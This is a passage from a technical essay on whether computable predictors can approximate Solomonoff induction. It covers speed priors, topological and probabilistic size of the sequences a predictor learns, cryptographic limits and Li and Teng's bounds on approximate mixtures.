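The proof turns the source into a decoder. Each string x gets an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is its estimated probability, and the strings x0 and x1 get parts of that interval. The decoder reads its input bits as the binary digits of a number and prints each symbol once the digits determine which interval contains the number. An input of about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits makes it print x in polynomial time. In the newer prior, this input alone contributes about μ(x) divided by a polynomial, so f(n) is a polynomial and the extra loss has order log n.

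The same argument fails for Schmidhuber's prior because a program's length counts twice. For n tosses of a fair coin, the decoder copies its n-bit input. This copying program contributes about 2⁻ⁿ/n to the newer prior, a factor of n below the true probability, but about 2⁻²ⁿ/n to Schmidhuber's prior, a factor of n · 2ⁿ below it. In general, the argument shows only that Schmidhuber's prior assigns x a probability of at least μ(x)² over a polynomial, instead of μ(x) over a polynomial. The bound on the extra loss then includes the whole entropy of the data, which is the expected loss of a predictor that knows μ and equals n bits for a fair coin.

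On a deterministic sequence μ(x) is 1, so squaring it has no effect. The program's length counts twice but does not grow with the data. Filan and colleagues use this to prove that the loss of Schmidhuber's prior grows at most logarithmically with sequence length on every sequence that a program prints in polynomial time.

A failed proof does not show that the predictions are bad. If S_Fast(x) were exactly proportional to μ(x)², its forecasts for a fair coin would be correct, because both continuations would still be equally likely. For a coin that lands on 1 three times out of four, the prior would give a 1 a probability of 90% instead of 75%, because squaring turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. It would still favour the more likely symbol, but too strongly. This is only suggestive, since the constant and polynomial factors that the formula leaves out could vary from string to string.

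Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee for random sources does not hold for Schmidhuber's prior. They listed the question as open in 2016, and no later work appears to have settled it. Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) claimed near-optimal computable predictions, but according to Filan and colleagues, the only loss bounds before theirs assumed data drawn from a prior like his.

Schmidhuber had less reason to worry about random sources, because *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* predicts that apparent noise, such as the timing of neutron decay, comes from a short and fast program. If so, the data are deterministic and the logarithmic bound may apply. But this is a conjecture about physics, and it doesn't help predict a source that merely behaves like a biased coin.

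### What the penalised mixtures cost to compute

Unlike M, both priors can be computed to any chosen relative accuracy. In phase i, the method runs every program of L ≤ i bits for 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, so a program that prints x in t steps first does so in about phase L + log₂ t. Each phase takes a little more than twice as long as the one before.

For Schmidhuber's prior, the contributions still missing after k phases add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ. The method can stop when this remainder is a small enough fraction of the total found so far. A copying program can print any string of n symbols, so the total is never much below 2⁻²ⁿ and about 2n phases are enough. The running time therefore grows exponentially with n, to roughly 10¹² steps for 20 arbitrary symbols and 10³⁰ for 50, ignoring smaller factors.

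The newer prior takes far longer to compute. After k phases, the method has not yet run the programs of k + 1 bits, and in the worst case all 2ᵏ⁺¹ of them print x within k + 1 steps. Together they would contribute 1/(k + 1), so the remainder may shrink only in proportion to 1/k, and the number of phases then grows exponentially with n. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of phases, so it is doubly exponential in n. For ten arbitrary symbols and 10% accuracy, this method needs over 20,000 phases and more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps. The double penalty for length breaks the proof for random sources, but it also makes Schmidhuber's prior much faster to compute.

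These figures are upper limits, and a better method might exist, but Filan and colleagues use a diagonal sequence to prove that no method runs in polynomial time for either prior. The following version of their argument covers both priors. Suppose a polynomial-time program calculated the prior to within 10%. We could then build a diagonal program that always prints the symbol with the lower calculated value. Allowing for the 10% error, each printed symbol cuts the true prior value of the output to at most 55% of what it was. After 1,000 symbols the value is below 10⁻²⁵⁹, and it keeps falling exponentially. But the diagonal program also runs in polynomial time, so the prior value of its output can fall no faster than one over a polynomial. This is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time program can calculate either prior to within 10%.

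### Fast on the sequences it learns

Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time (Theorem 19), because the method stops as soon as the probability that later phases could add is small. If an L-bit program prints data of length n in n² steps, the prior probability of the data is at least 2⁻²ᴸ/n², so the method finds most of it within about 2L + 2 log₂ n phases. This works even if nobody knows in advance that such a program exists.

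A prediction also requires the value of the continuation that does not occur. This value cannot be too small either, since a short program can run the true program for n symbols and then print either symbol. Writing down n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, and counting these bits twice gives a factor of about n⁴, which is still polynomial.

The polynomial includes a constant factor of 2²ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit quadruples the time. For a 20-bit program that takes n² steps, calculating the prior of the first 1,000 symbols to within 10% takes about 10²¹ steps, or tens of thousands of years at a billion steps per second. For a 100-bit program, the constant factor alone is about 10⁶⁰.

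This result does not contradict the proof that the prior takes more than polynomial time, because that proof requires only that some strings take longer. On the method's own diagonal sequence, the prior's value falls by almost half with each symbol, so the method needs nearly one more phase per symbol and its running time grows exponentially. The diagonal program is also slow because it has to run the method. Its output is therefore not a polynomial-time sequence, and the guarantee does not apply to it.

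The newer prior lacks this advantage. On polynomial-time sequences, the same method still needs exponential time.

| | Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast | Newer prior, S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program of L bits and t steps | 2⁻²ᴸ/t | 2⁻ᴸ/t |
| Extra loss on polynomial-time sequences | order log n | order log n |
| Extra loss on random sources estimable in polynomial time | open | order log n |
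| Known time on arbitrary strings | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Known time on polynomial-time sequences | polynomial | exponential |

### A penalty or a cap?

A penalty on running time, unlike a cap such as Vovk's, needs no time limit chosen in advance. A penalised mixture also includes every program from the start, whereas a growing length cap excludes each program until the cap reaches its length.

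A cap can do much worse than a penalty when it excludes the program that prints the data, and somewhat better when it doesn't. Suppose the cap is n² steps and a 100-bit program prints the data in n³ steps. If no program within the cap prints the same sequence, the capped mixture eventually loses one bit per symbol, or about a million bits over a million symbols. The newer speed prior, which penalises slow programs, loses at most about 160 bits. If the program takes only n² steps, a capped mixture that includes it from the start loses little more than 100 bits however long the data are. The speed prior's bound is then 140 bits at a million symbols and rises with the length of the data.

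Penalising slow hypotheses avoids having to choose a polynomial, but so does a cap that grows faster than every polynomial. With a cap of n to the power log₂ n, every polynomial-time program eventually qualifies, and the mixture's loss on the program's sequence stays bounded. Such a mixture takes more than polynomial time on all data, even easy data. Computing Schmidhuber's prior takes that long only when the data have no short and fast program, and we don't need to know beforehand whether they have one. No similar reduction in running time is known for the newer prior, which has better guarantees on random sources.

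Nobody can compute either prior in full on data of any length. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) starts from Schmidhuber's prior but fixes the program length and brings back a cap of n² steps to keep the running time polynomial. As the paper notes, the result is not guaranteed to converge to the speed prior.

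## Are the sequences that a bounded predictor misses only contrived ones?

A diagonal sequence comes from a program built to contradict one predictor at every step. An obvious objection is that natural processes, such as the weather, don't compute our predictions and then contradict them. A diagonal sequence is also a problem mainly for the predictor it comes from, as 101010… was for the majority rule.

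The gap is also easy to fix once someone has pointed it out. Belot (2020) proves in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* that for any computable predictor and any family of sequences that a program can list, some computable predictor learns the whole family and every sequence the original predictor learns. After each mistake, the new predictor switches between the original predictor and a rule that follows the first listed sequence that fits the data so far. It can make infinitely many mistakes on a sequence only if both methods do, so it learns every sequence that either method learns.

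The missed sequences therefore matter only if there are very many of them, or if they come from something other than a program designed to defeat the predictor.

### How many sequences does a predictor miss?

A predictor learns exactly the sequences that follow its guesses forever after some finite initial string. Each finite string determines one such sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings, so every predictor learns countably many sequences and misses uncountably many.

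This count does not measure what a predictor loses by being computable, because it also holds for the universal mixture M. All but countably many of the missed sequences are uncomputable, and no program could have predicted them. Among computable sequences, the learned and the missed ones are both countably infinite, and every finite string can be continued into a sequence of either kind. As Belot notes, the two sets therefore have the same size and topological structure.

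The Banach–Mazur game does separate them. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to append a string of any length. Player 1 wins if the sequence belongs to a given set, and Player 2 wins otherwise. If Player 2 has a strategy that always wins, the set is called meagre. Such a set is small in the sense that any finite beginning can be continued into a sequence outside it. If a program can carry out Player 2's strategy, the set is effectively meagre.

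The class of all computable sequences is not effectively meagre, because Player 1 can append a single 0 on every turn against any computable method, and the resulting sequence is computable. But for each computable predictor, the set of sequences it learns is effectively meagre. Belot shows in *Mechanical Turkeys* that this remains true if the predictor only has to beat random guessing, meaning its error rate eventually stays below some number smaller than one half.

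Player 2 wins by running the predictor on the string so far, appending the opposite of its guess, and repeating this until fewer than a third of all guesses are right. If the string has 1,000 symbols at the start of the turn, a little over 2,000 more are enough. Player 1 then adds whatever he likes, and Player 2 does the same, so the success rate falls below a third infinitely often. An adversary can therefore defeat a predictor without controlling every symbol, as long as its turns can be as long as it needs.

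M learns every computable sequence, but a computable predictor learns only a part of that class that is negligible in this sense. Similarly, the sequences that a polynomial-time predictor learns have measure zero within the class E, as the fourth section showed with betting strategies.

### A large set can have probability zero

These results do not show that failure is likely, because a set can be large in the topological sense and still have probability zero. The sequences that violate the law of large numbers form such a set. If a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of 1s tends to one half with probability 1. But the set of sequences with this property is meagre, because Player 2 can always append 1s until they make up more than two thirds of the string.

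The two senses of "large" differ because a move's probability doesn't matter in the game. After 1,000 tosses with 500 of each symbol, Player 2 needs 501 more 1s in a row. A fair coin produces that run with probability about 10⁻¹⁵¹, but Player 2 can play it in a single move.

The same thing happens for every source of data. Belot cites a classical theorem that every probability measure on infinite binary sequences gives probability 1 to some meagre set. A predictor can therefore succeed with probability 1 even if the set of sequences on which it succeeds is topologically negligible. *Pride and Probability* reports a related point that Kevin Kelly made in 1996 about the number of failures. In some learning problems, the learner converges to the truth with probability 1 but fails on uncountably many data streams.

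The betting version of size is closer to probability, but its bets are at even odds, so it measures size relative to fair coin flips. By this standard, a class is small if its sequences share a pattern that a program can exploit, as in the class of all sequences that eventually repeat. Someone who believes that the world's data has exploitable patterns has no reason to expect that data to resemble a typical member of a larger class.

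Belot extends the topological result to sources that generate data at random. Each source is a probability measure, and a predictor learns it if the predicted probabilities approach the true ones except on a vanishing share of steps. Two measures are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to all strings up to some length. For any given predictor, the set of measures it learns is meagre. The proof keeps a source nearly unchanged for its first symbols, then gives probability 9/10 to a symbol that the predictor gives no more probability than the other. This change is always possible because closeness restricts only the early symbols.

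Belot acknowledges that this result depends on the choice of topology, and that there are other natural notions of closeness between measures. He concludes that adopting a method of learning is a bet about what the world is like. That seems right, but the size theorems don't show how likely the bet is to succeed. They count every sequence that extends the data so far, whereas a forecaster wants to know which extensions to expect.

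### What a deadline costs

The size results assume that the predictor always answers. Without this requirement, a program can do well on all computable sequences, though it still cannot learn them all. *Mechanical Turkeys* describes such a program that Karlis Podnieks gave in 1975. After n symbols, it runs in parallel the first log₂ n programs on a fixed list until one has reproduced the data and printed a further symbol, which becomes the predictor's guess.

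Suppose the 20th program on the list generates the data. From about the millionth symbol on, the predictor can always use this program, so it always gives an answer. Each program can cause at most one wrong guess, so after n symbols the predictor has made at most log₂ n wrong guesses, which is at most about 20 in the first million symbols and 30 in the first billion. Its error rate tends to zero on every computable sequence.

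The diagonal construction does not work against this predictor, because the diagonal program needs each guess before it can print the opposite. At some step no program on the short list fits the data, so the predictor searches forever and the diagonal program never prints an infinite sequence.

However, there is no computable limit on how long the predictor takes to answer. If there were, we could stop it at that limit and guess 0, which would give a predictor that always answers and has a vanishing error rate on every computable sequence. The Banach–Mazur argument rules that out. A time-limited predictor always answers, so the size results apply to it.

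Topological size is a poor guide to whether a class of sequences is natural. Call a sequence self-describing if it starts with k 0s followed by a 1, and the kth program on a fixed list of programs prints it. A simple program learns all such sequences by counting the opening 0s and running the program with that number, but no predictor that always answers can learn them all. The class is a coding trick, yet Lance Fortnow and colleagues proved in 1998 that it is not topologically small in the sense of being effectively meagre.

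### Coin tosses in place of an adversary

The calibration example in the second section used an adversary that made the event happen exactly when the forecast was 1/2 or lower. V'yugin (2006), in *On impossibility of sequential algorithmic forecasting*, replaces this adversary with a machine that reads fair coin tosses. For any ε > 0, he constructs a machine that prints, with probability at least 1 − ε, an infinite sequence on which no program's forecasts are calibrated.

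Suppose a forecasting program gives an answer at every step of the sequence, though it may stall on all other data. Then some computable rule selects infinitely many steps on which the average forecast does not approach the actual frequency of 1s. The same machine works against every forecasting program. V'yugin had published a similar construction in 1998, but it assumed that the forecasts came from a single probability measure over all sequences.

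V'yugin's 1998 theorem states no time limit, and by "efficiently" he means that an algorithm can carry out the procedure. Legg cites the result as an "efficient randomised procedure", which a reader could take to mean a fast one. A fast procedure would make the result much more threatening.

When V'yugin's machine succeeds, it eventually exceeds any given computable time limit, except with probability zero. Suppose instead that it always printed its nth symbol within some computable time limit. We could then calculate the probability of every string it might print by trying all the coin tosses it could read in that time. A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that forecasts from these true probabilities are calibrated with probability 1. The machine's output would then almost always have a calibrated forecaster, which contradicts V'yugin's theorem. The argument also covers a machine that meets the limit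 only on some runs, because we can modify it to print 0s forever after its first missed deadline.

For the same reason, ε cannot be zero, since the machine must sometimes stall forever. Its output probabilities form a semimeasure that a program can approximate only from below. M has bounded regret against this semimeasure, but no computable predictor can use this bound.

V'yugin's theorem therefore answers part of the objection, because it shows that sequences that defeat every forecasting program can arise without an adversary that knows the program. But a natural process that delivers data at a steady rate, with probabilities a program could calculate, produces such a sequence with probability zero.

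The failure also depends on tests with sharp thresholds, such as "select the days when the forecast is at most 1/2". V'yugin reports that Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, and separately Vladimir Vovk, constructed computable forecasters that pass smoother tests on every sequence. Vovk's forecaster prevents a sceptic from ever making money by betting against its forecasts. The sceptic first announces how much he would bet at each possible forecast, and the amount must vary continuously with the forecast. If he would bet on rain at 30% and against it at 50%, then at some forecast in between he would bet nothing, and the forecaster announces that one. If he would bet on rain at every forecast, the forecaster announces 100%, where a bet on rain cannot win.

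This guarantee is much weaker than learning. For example, a forecaster that always predicts 50% on the sequence 010101… passes the test that compares each forecast with how often the event follows it.

### A secret seed of 128 bits

Cryptography provides sequences that are fast to produce but that no practical predictor can predict much better than chance. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long output. It is secure if no program with a feasible running time can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Encryption software uses such generators, so their output is part of ordinary internet traffic.

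Suppose a feasible predictor tries to guess a million output symbols of a generator whose 128-bit seed was chosen by tossing coins. If the generator is secure, about half a million of the guesses are wrong. If the predictor were instead right 51% of the time on average, we could test whether a string came from the generator by counting the right guesses. On a million coin tosses, the count would be about 500,000, give or take 500, and would practically never exceed 505,000. On the generator's output, the count would average 510,000, so it would have to exceed 505,000 for at least one seed in a hundred, which is often enough for the test to break the generator.

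A mixture with unlimited time does far better because it can include the generator's output for every seed. Each output gets weight 2⁻¹²⁸, so by the usual regret bound the mixture makes at most 128 errors.

| Predictor | Wrong guesses in 1,000,000 | Log loss | Runs of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feasible predictor chosen before the seed | about 500,000 | about 1,000,000 bits or more | few enough to be feasible |
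| Equal mixture over all seeds | at most 128 | at most 128 bits | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Generator with the right seed stored | none | none | 1 |

M is not given the generator in advance, so the bound on its errors is 128 plus the length of the generator's code plus a constant. At a billion seeds per second, the equal mixture would take about 10²² years to go through all the seeds once.

This failure occurs because there are too many hypotheses to run, not because their running time is capped. Each of the 2¹²⁸ hypotheses is a short program that runs quickly, so a generous polynomial cap admits them all, and the regret bound for a capped mixture applies. If the mixture raises its length cap with the data, as log₂ n, the right program enters only after more than 2¹²⁸ symbols. Until then, the mixture has no better than even odds of predicting the next symbol, though it does learn the sequence in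 the limit.

These sequences also differ from the hard ones in Legg's Theorem 6.1, which require information that a predictor cannot get by observing the sequence. Here the data contain the information needed, since after 200 symbols almost certainly only one seed still fits them. However, no feasible computation finds that seed.

Still, no feasible rival can do more than negligibly better than the feasible predictor's 50% forecast unless it knows the seed. A program with the right seed stored in it is just as fast and never errs, so the 50% forecaster's regret against it is a million bits. The forecaster's regret is small against any feasible rival fixed before the seed was drawn, and that is the relevant comparison for someone choosing a predictor in advance.

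The output of a pseudorandom generator is contrived in the sense that people design generators to be unpredictable. But unlike a diagonal program, the generator does not run the predictor, and a single secure generator defeats all feasible predictors. Schmidhuber conjectures that apparent physical noise comes from a short and fast program. If that program behaved like a secure generator, feasible predictors would miss natural noise too, but there is no direct evidence for this. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence for security is that many attempts to break the generators in use have failed.

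### If short descriptions were easy to detect

The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. For a million symbols from the generator, this is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code. For a million coin tosses, it is almost certainly close to a million bits. An efficient program that estimated time-bounded complexity even to within a factor of two could therefore tell the generator's output from coin tosses, which would break every such generator.

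Meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to measure complexity, also has results in the opposite direction. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys ways to turn an algorithm that detects strings with short descriptions into a learning algorithm. One part, on Solomonoff induction, examines when estimates of time-bounded complexity are enough to predict efficiently from shortest programs.

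Let Q(x) be the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when the machine is fed coin tosses and has a fixed time limit for each symbol. If an efficient program could calculate Q(x) accurately, the ratio Q(x1)/Q(x) would give an efficient forecast of the next symbol. If a program of L bits, which may toss further coins, generates the data within the limit, then Q assigns every string at least about 2⁻ᴸ times its true probability, and Solomonoff's theorem applies to Q as it does to M.

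That also determines how much data the predictor needs. The squared gaps between its forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 L on average, so over n symbols the mean squared gap is at most 0.35 L/n. To bring the typical gap down to δ, it is enough to have

n ≈ 0.35 · L / δ²

symbols. For a source of 1,000 bits and a typical gap of 0.01, this is 3.5 million symbols. The time limit does not appear in the formula, so a slower source makes Q harder to calculate but does not require more data.

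Description lengths are less precise than Q. An error of one bit in a length changes the corresponding probability by a factor of two, so lengths alone cannot distinguish a 60% chance from a 40% one. A time limit also makes it harder to divide the problem into steps. For ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, describing x and then y given x takes about as many bits as describing the pair at once, a property called symmetry of information. Goldberg and colleagues note that this property fails in general for time-bounded versions.

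A cryptographic example suggests why. Let y be 1,000 random bits, and let x be a scrambled version of y that is easy to compute and hard to undo. Describing the pair takes about 1,000 bits, since a program can store y and compute x from it. Describing x alone also takes about 1,000 bits. Without a time limit, y would need almost no further bits given x, because a program could search for the string that scrambles to x. Under the limit, that search is too slow, and y may need many more bits.

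One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptographers have proved that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, so a predictor could efficiently predict all efficiently generated sequences only if there were no one-way functions. No one knows whether they exist. Goldberg and colleagues therefore describe learning all efficiently samplable distributions as intractable under cryptographic conjectures.

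They also point out that many of the techniques carry over to narrower learning tasks, which are more likely to have efficient algorithms. For a coin of unknown bias, Laplace's rule needs only the counts of heads and tails.

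## Does approximating the uncomputable ideal preserve its guarantees?

Approximation preserves the guarantees only in part. A predictor that stays close to the universal mixture M keeps a finite error on every computable source. But closeness is measured as an average over all sources, so the error on any one source can grow in inverse proportion to its weight in M. No computable predictor stays close to M forever.

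Defenders of M usually present it as a target rather than a method. Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff, who wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Ideal epistemologists treat rationality similarly, setting norms that no bounded reasoner can satisfy but that such reasoners should come as close to as they can.

### Raising the caps and lengthening the data

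The usual way to approximate M is to cap every quantity in its definition that may be infinite. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) limits each program to L bits, s steps and n printed symbols. The capped prior of a string x is the sum of 2^(−program length) over all programs that print x within these limits. As the limits increase, the capped prior of x rises to M(x).

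M's guarantees, however, concern predictions as the string x grows. If we fix the caps, even as functions of x's length, the capped mixture never learns its own diagonal sequence, although M learns that sequence. So being able to raise the caps without limit does not show that any particular approximation inherits M's guarantees.

### What a small gap can cost

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure how much accuracy a predictor ρ loses if it is only near a mixture ξ. Suppose that the mixture generates the data, by drawing a hypothesis according to the weights and then a sequence from that hypothesis. The gap between ρ and ξ is ρ's expected regret against ξ on such data, summed over the whole infinite sequence. If the gap is at most η bits and a hypothesis μ has weight w, then ρ's total squared error on data from μ is at most

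1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The constant is a rounded value of e ln 2/(e − 1). Li and Teng add the squared gaps for both symbols, so their totals are twice those in Solomonoff's theorem.

The exact mixture also incurs the first term. The second arises because the mixture draws μ with probability w, so a regret of η/w on μ's data adds only η to the average. A predictor can also beat the mixture on some sources, which leaves room for a larger regret on μ. Li and Teng prove that this adds at most a constant factor.

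For w = 2⁻²⁰ and η = 0.01, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500. The bound on the total squared error is about 11,500, compared with about 14 for the exact mixture.

| Weight of the hypothesis | log₂(1/w) | η/w for η = 0.01 | Largest η for which the second term does not exceed the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 | about 10 | 0.01 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | about 10,500 | 0.00002 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
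| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |

For the universal mixture, the weight of a source is about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity (the length of its shortest program), so the bound becomes a constant times K + η · 2ᴷ. The bound grows linearly with K for the exact mixture but may grow exponentially with K for an approximation.

### A predictor that fails only on rare data

Li and Teng show that the second term cannot be removed. They take a perfect predictor and make it predict badly where the mixture assigns very little probability.

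Suppose a sequence starts with twenty particular symbols and continues with 0s for ever, and the mixture gives those twenty symbols a probability of 2⁻²⁰. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except after this start, where it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 for the next 10,485 steps, as long as only 0s follow. At each of these steps, ρ's log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most one bit. Data drawn from the mixture begin this way about once in a million draws, so the average extra loss is at most 10,485 · 2⁻²⁰, just under 0.01 bits. On the sequence itself, ρ gives a probability of 1/2 to each of 10,485 consecutive 0s, so its extra squared error is about 5,240. This is within a factor of about 2.2 of the upper bound if the whole sequence also has a weight of about 2⁻²⁰.

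A full proof has to deal with this last condition, because a program for the sequence must specify where the twenty symbols end. This takes extra bits, so the weight of the sequence may be lower than the probability of its start. Li and Teng close the difference by using starts that mark their own length. Each consists of m 1s, then a 0, then m further symbols that no short program can produce. They obtain infinitely many sources on which some predictor within η of the universal mixture has an error of order η · 2ᴷ.

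Sources of this kind need not look contrived. One example is the secure generator from the last section, run on a random 128-bit seed. If this source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the universal mixture, the mixture loses at most about 1,130 bits over a million symbols, while a feasible predictor loses about a million. But at that weight the source adds only about 10⁻²⁹⁵ bits to the average gap, so a predictor could fail on it completely and still look almost perfect on average.

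### Averages over the prior

The approximation adds almost no error on average over all sources, weighted as in the mixture. Li and Teng prove that this average excess is at most 0.69 η, or 0.007 for η = 0.01.

Averaging the earlier bound would not produce this result. It contains η/w, and weighting each such term by w gives η for every hypothesis in the pool, which adds up to infinity if the pool is infinite. Li and Teng instead use an exact identity, which one step of prediction illustrates. Suppose two sources are equally likely, and one gives the next 1 a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. The mixture predicts 0.5. For any other prediction r, the average squared gap is

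0.09 + (r − 0.5)²

The 0.09 comes from not knowing the source, and it applies to the mixture too. The remainder depends only on the distance between r and the mixture's prediction. Summing over all steps gives the theorem. The identity holds for squared error and log loss, but Li and Teng give a counterexample for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

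A predictor can have an excellent average score and still make very large errors on individual sources. Testing it on sources sampled from the prior measures that average.

The sources in use may have different weights from those in training. If no source is more than C times as likely in use as it was in training, the excess error over the ideal predictor for the new weights is at most

0.69 · (√log₂C + √(Cη))²

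Suppose the sources in use form a family that had one thousandth of the training weight, so C = 1,000. With η = 0.01, the bound is about 28. If we raise the family's share of the training data to a tenth and train to the same η, the bound falls to about 3. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add data from important but rare families.

They also consider changing the training objective. A predictor that minimises the average squared log loss, instead of the average log loss, is penalised more heavily for a large failure on rare data. √(η/w) then replaces the term η/w, where η is now the excess in the new objective, so a ratio of 10,500 would contribute about 100. The new objective also adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the length of the data.

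### A finite horizon for computable predictors

The theorem places no limit on how ρ is computed, and Li and Teng do not discuss whether a computable ρ can satisfy its condition when the target is the universal mixture. The diagonal argument implies that none can, because every computable predictor has an infinite gap to the universal mixture over the whole infinite sequence. If the gap were finite, then by the theorem the predictor's total squared error would be finite on every computable source. But the predictor's own diagonal sequence is a computable source, and every symbol in it adds at least 1/2 to the error, so the total is infinite.

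Li and Teng's proof also works for the first n symbols alone, using the gap up to that point, so the theorem still applies to a computable predictor up to a finite horizon. Combined with the diagonal sequence, the proof limits how long the gap can stay small. If the diagonal sequence of ρ has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the gap passes 0.01 within about 17,000 symbols. If the weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the gap is guaranteed to pass 0.01 only by about 10²⁹⁹ symbols. Predictors with long programs can therefore stay close to the ideal for longer, as Legg's theorems would suggest, though the gap may open much earlier on other sources.

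For each horizon n there is a computable predictor with as small a gap as we like, because a program can store a finite table of the mixture's probabilities for all strings up to that length. The difficulty is finding the table, since no general method can determine how high the caps must go to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a program could take any n and any tolerance and return caps that bring the capped mixture within that tolerance over n symbols. A predictor could then use caps with a tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ for its nth symbol. It would be computable and its total gap would be at most one bit, which is impossible.

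There is no such horizon if the target is itself computable. The theorem holds for any mixture of measures, including one whose hypotheses all run within a time cap. A computable predictor can stay within a finite gap of such a mixture forever, and its error is then finite on every source in that smaller class.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate a capped mixture by training neural networks. If random programs generate the training sequences, the mixture of those programs has the lowest average log loss of any predictor, and any other predictor's excess loss equals the gap η. Training that lowers the loss therefore moves the network toward the mixture without requiring anyone to compute it.

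Their programs are random strings in a seven-instruction language that can express any computation. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. To save time, the researchers sampled programs from a distribution that yields 137 times as many interesting ones as uniform sampling. They prove that changing the sampling distribution keeps the uncapped mixture universal, as long as every program retains a positive probability and a few mild conditions hold.

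The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes on 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. The networks included Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, older networks that process one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They then measured accuracy and regret on 6,000 test sequences.

On the outputs of random programs, larger networks had lower regret, and regret rose with the length of the program behind the sequence. Computing the exact mixture took too much computation, so the comparison used an upper bound on its loss, calculated from the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that printed the data. Every network had a lower loss than this bound. That is encouraging, since the networks never saw the program, but it does not determine the gap η. The bound counts only one program, while the mixture sums over all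 the programs that print the same output, so its loss may be much lower.

A second experiment used random sources in which the chance of each symbol depends on a varying number of symbols just before it. The Context Tree Weighting algorithm computes the optimal mixture for these sources exactly. The largest Transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close, so training can produce a nearly exact mixture over a class far narrower than all programs.

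Both results are for sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. When the researchers extended the sequences to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers failed on these sources, while the LSTMs did best. A network that approximates a mixture up to one length may therefore stop approximating it soon after, at lengths far shorter than those where any diagonal argument applies.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on random programs could handle 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The Transformers transferred best, with a small increase in accuracy. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks mimic the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

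It is also unclear how much data such training needs. Li and Teng prove that the error from a finite sample falls exponentially with the number of training sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely string. If every binary string of length n is possible, that probability is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the bound becomes useful only after roughly 4ⁿ sequences, which is about 10¹² for strings of 20 symbols and 10¹⁵⁴ for strings of 256. A sharper proof might show that far fewer are enough, but this one does not explain success with 64 million sequences.

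*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) places the same approach in a wider account of learning as compression. According to Li and Teng, the paper describes a trained network as storing inference done in advance and approximating a Bayesian mixture each time it reads new data. The paper also names imperfect training as an important open problem for this account, and Li and Teng set out to address that problem.

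Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples might be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is not enough to infer Solomonoff's prior. Ordinary file compressors also favour statistically regular strings without weighting programs by their length, so a low log loss does not by itself show that a network weights programs this way. The point is sound, but it applies more to text than to the experiment above, where the researchers knew which distribution generated the data.

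Ebtekar and colleagues raise a different doubt about the experiment. Fitting the training sequences does not determine how a network behaves on unseen ones, so the synthetic data alone cannot explain why the networks generalised. Part of the explanation must be the inductive biases the networks had before training.

### Approximations to which mixture?

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders of Solomonoff's predictor cannot give both of their usual answers to two objections, a dilemma that Sterkenburg summarises. The first objection is that the predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. Defenders answer that on data from a computable measure, all universal mixtures converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other. The second objection is that M is not computable, and defenders answer that we can use a computable approximation. But a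 computable approximation is not universal, so two approximations need not converge to each other.

For example, suppose two capped mixtures have the same limit of n² steps but run on different machines. The data has a program that takes n² steps on the first machine, but its fastest program on the second takes n³. The first mixture's probability for the correct symbol tends to 1, while the second's stays at 1/2.

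Neth's argument succeeds against anyone who wants agreement on all computable data. It does not rule out agreement on a smaller class, because if the true source is in both hypothesis pools, both mixtures converge to it. A defender can therefore avoid the dilemma by specifying the class in advance, but then the guarantee is no longer universal.

Sterkenburg questions whether it is informative to call a method an "approximation" of Solomonoff's predictor, M. He argues that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and finite caps so that the method counts as an approximation of that machine's mixture. Suppose a machine's code for the method is one bit long, and its code for every other hypothesis starts with a hundred extra bits. The machine is still universal, but if we cap hypotheses at 100 bits, the mixture contains only the chosen method. "Always predict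 a 0 with probability 0.9" is an approximation to M in this sense. So we learn nothing about machine learning from the claim that its methods approximate M.

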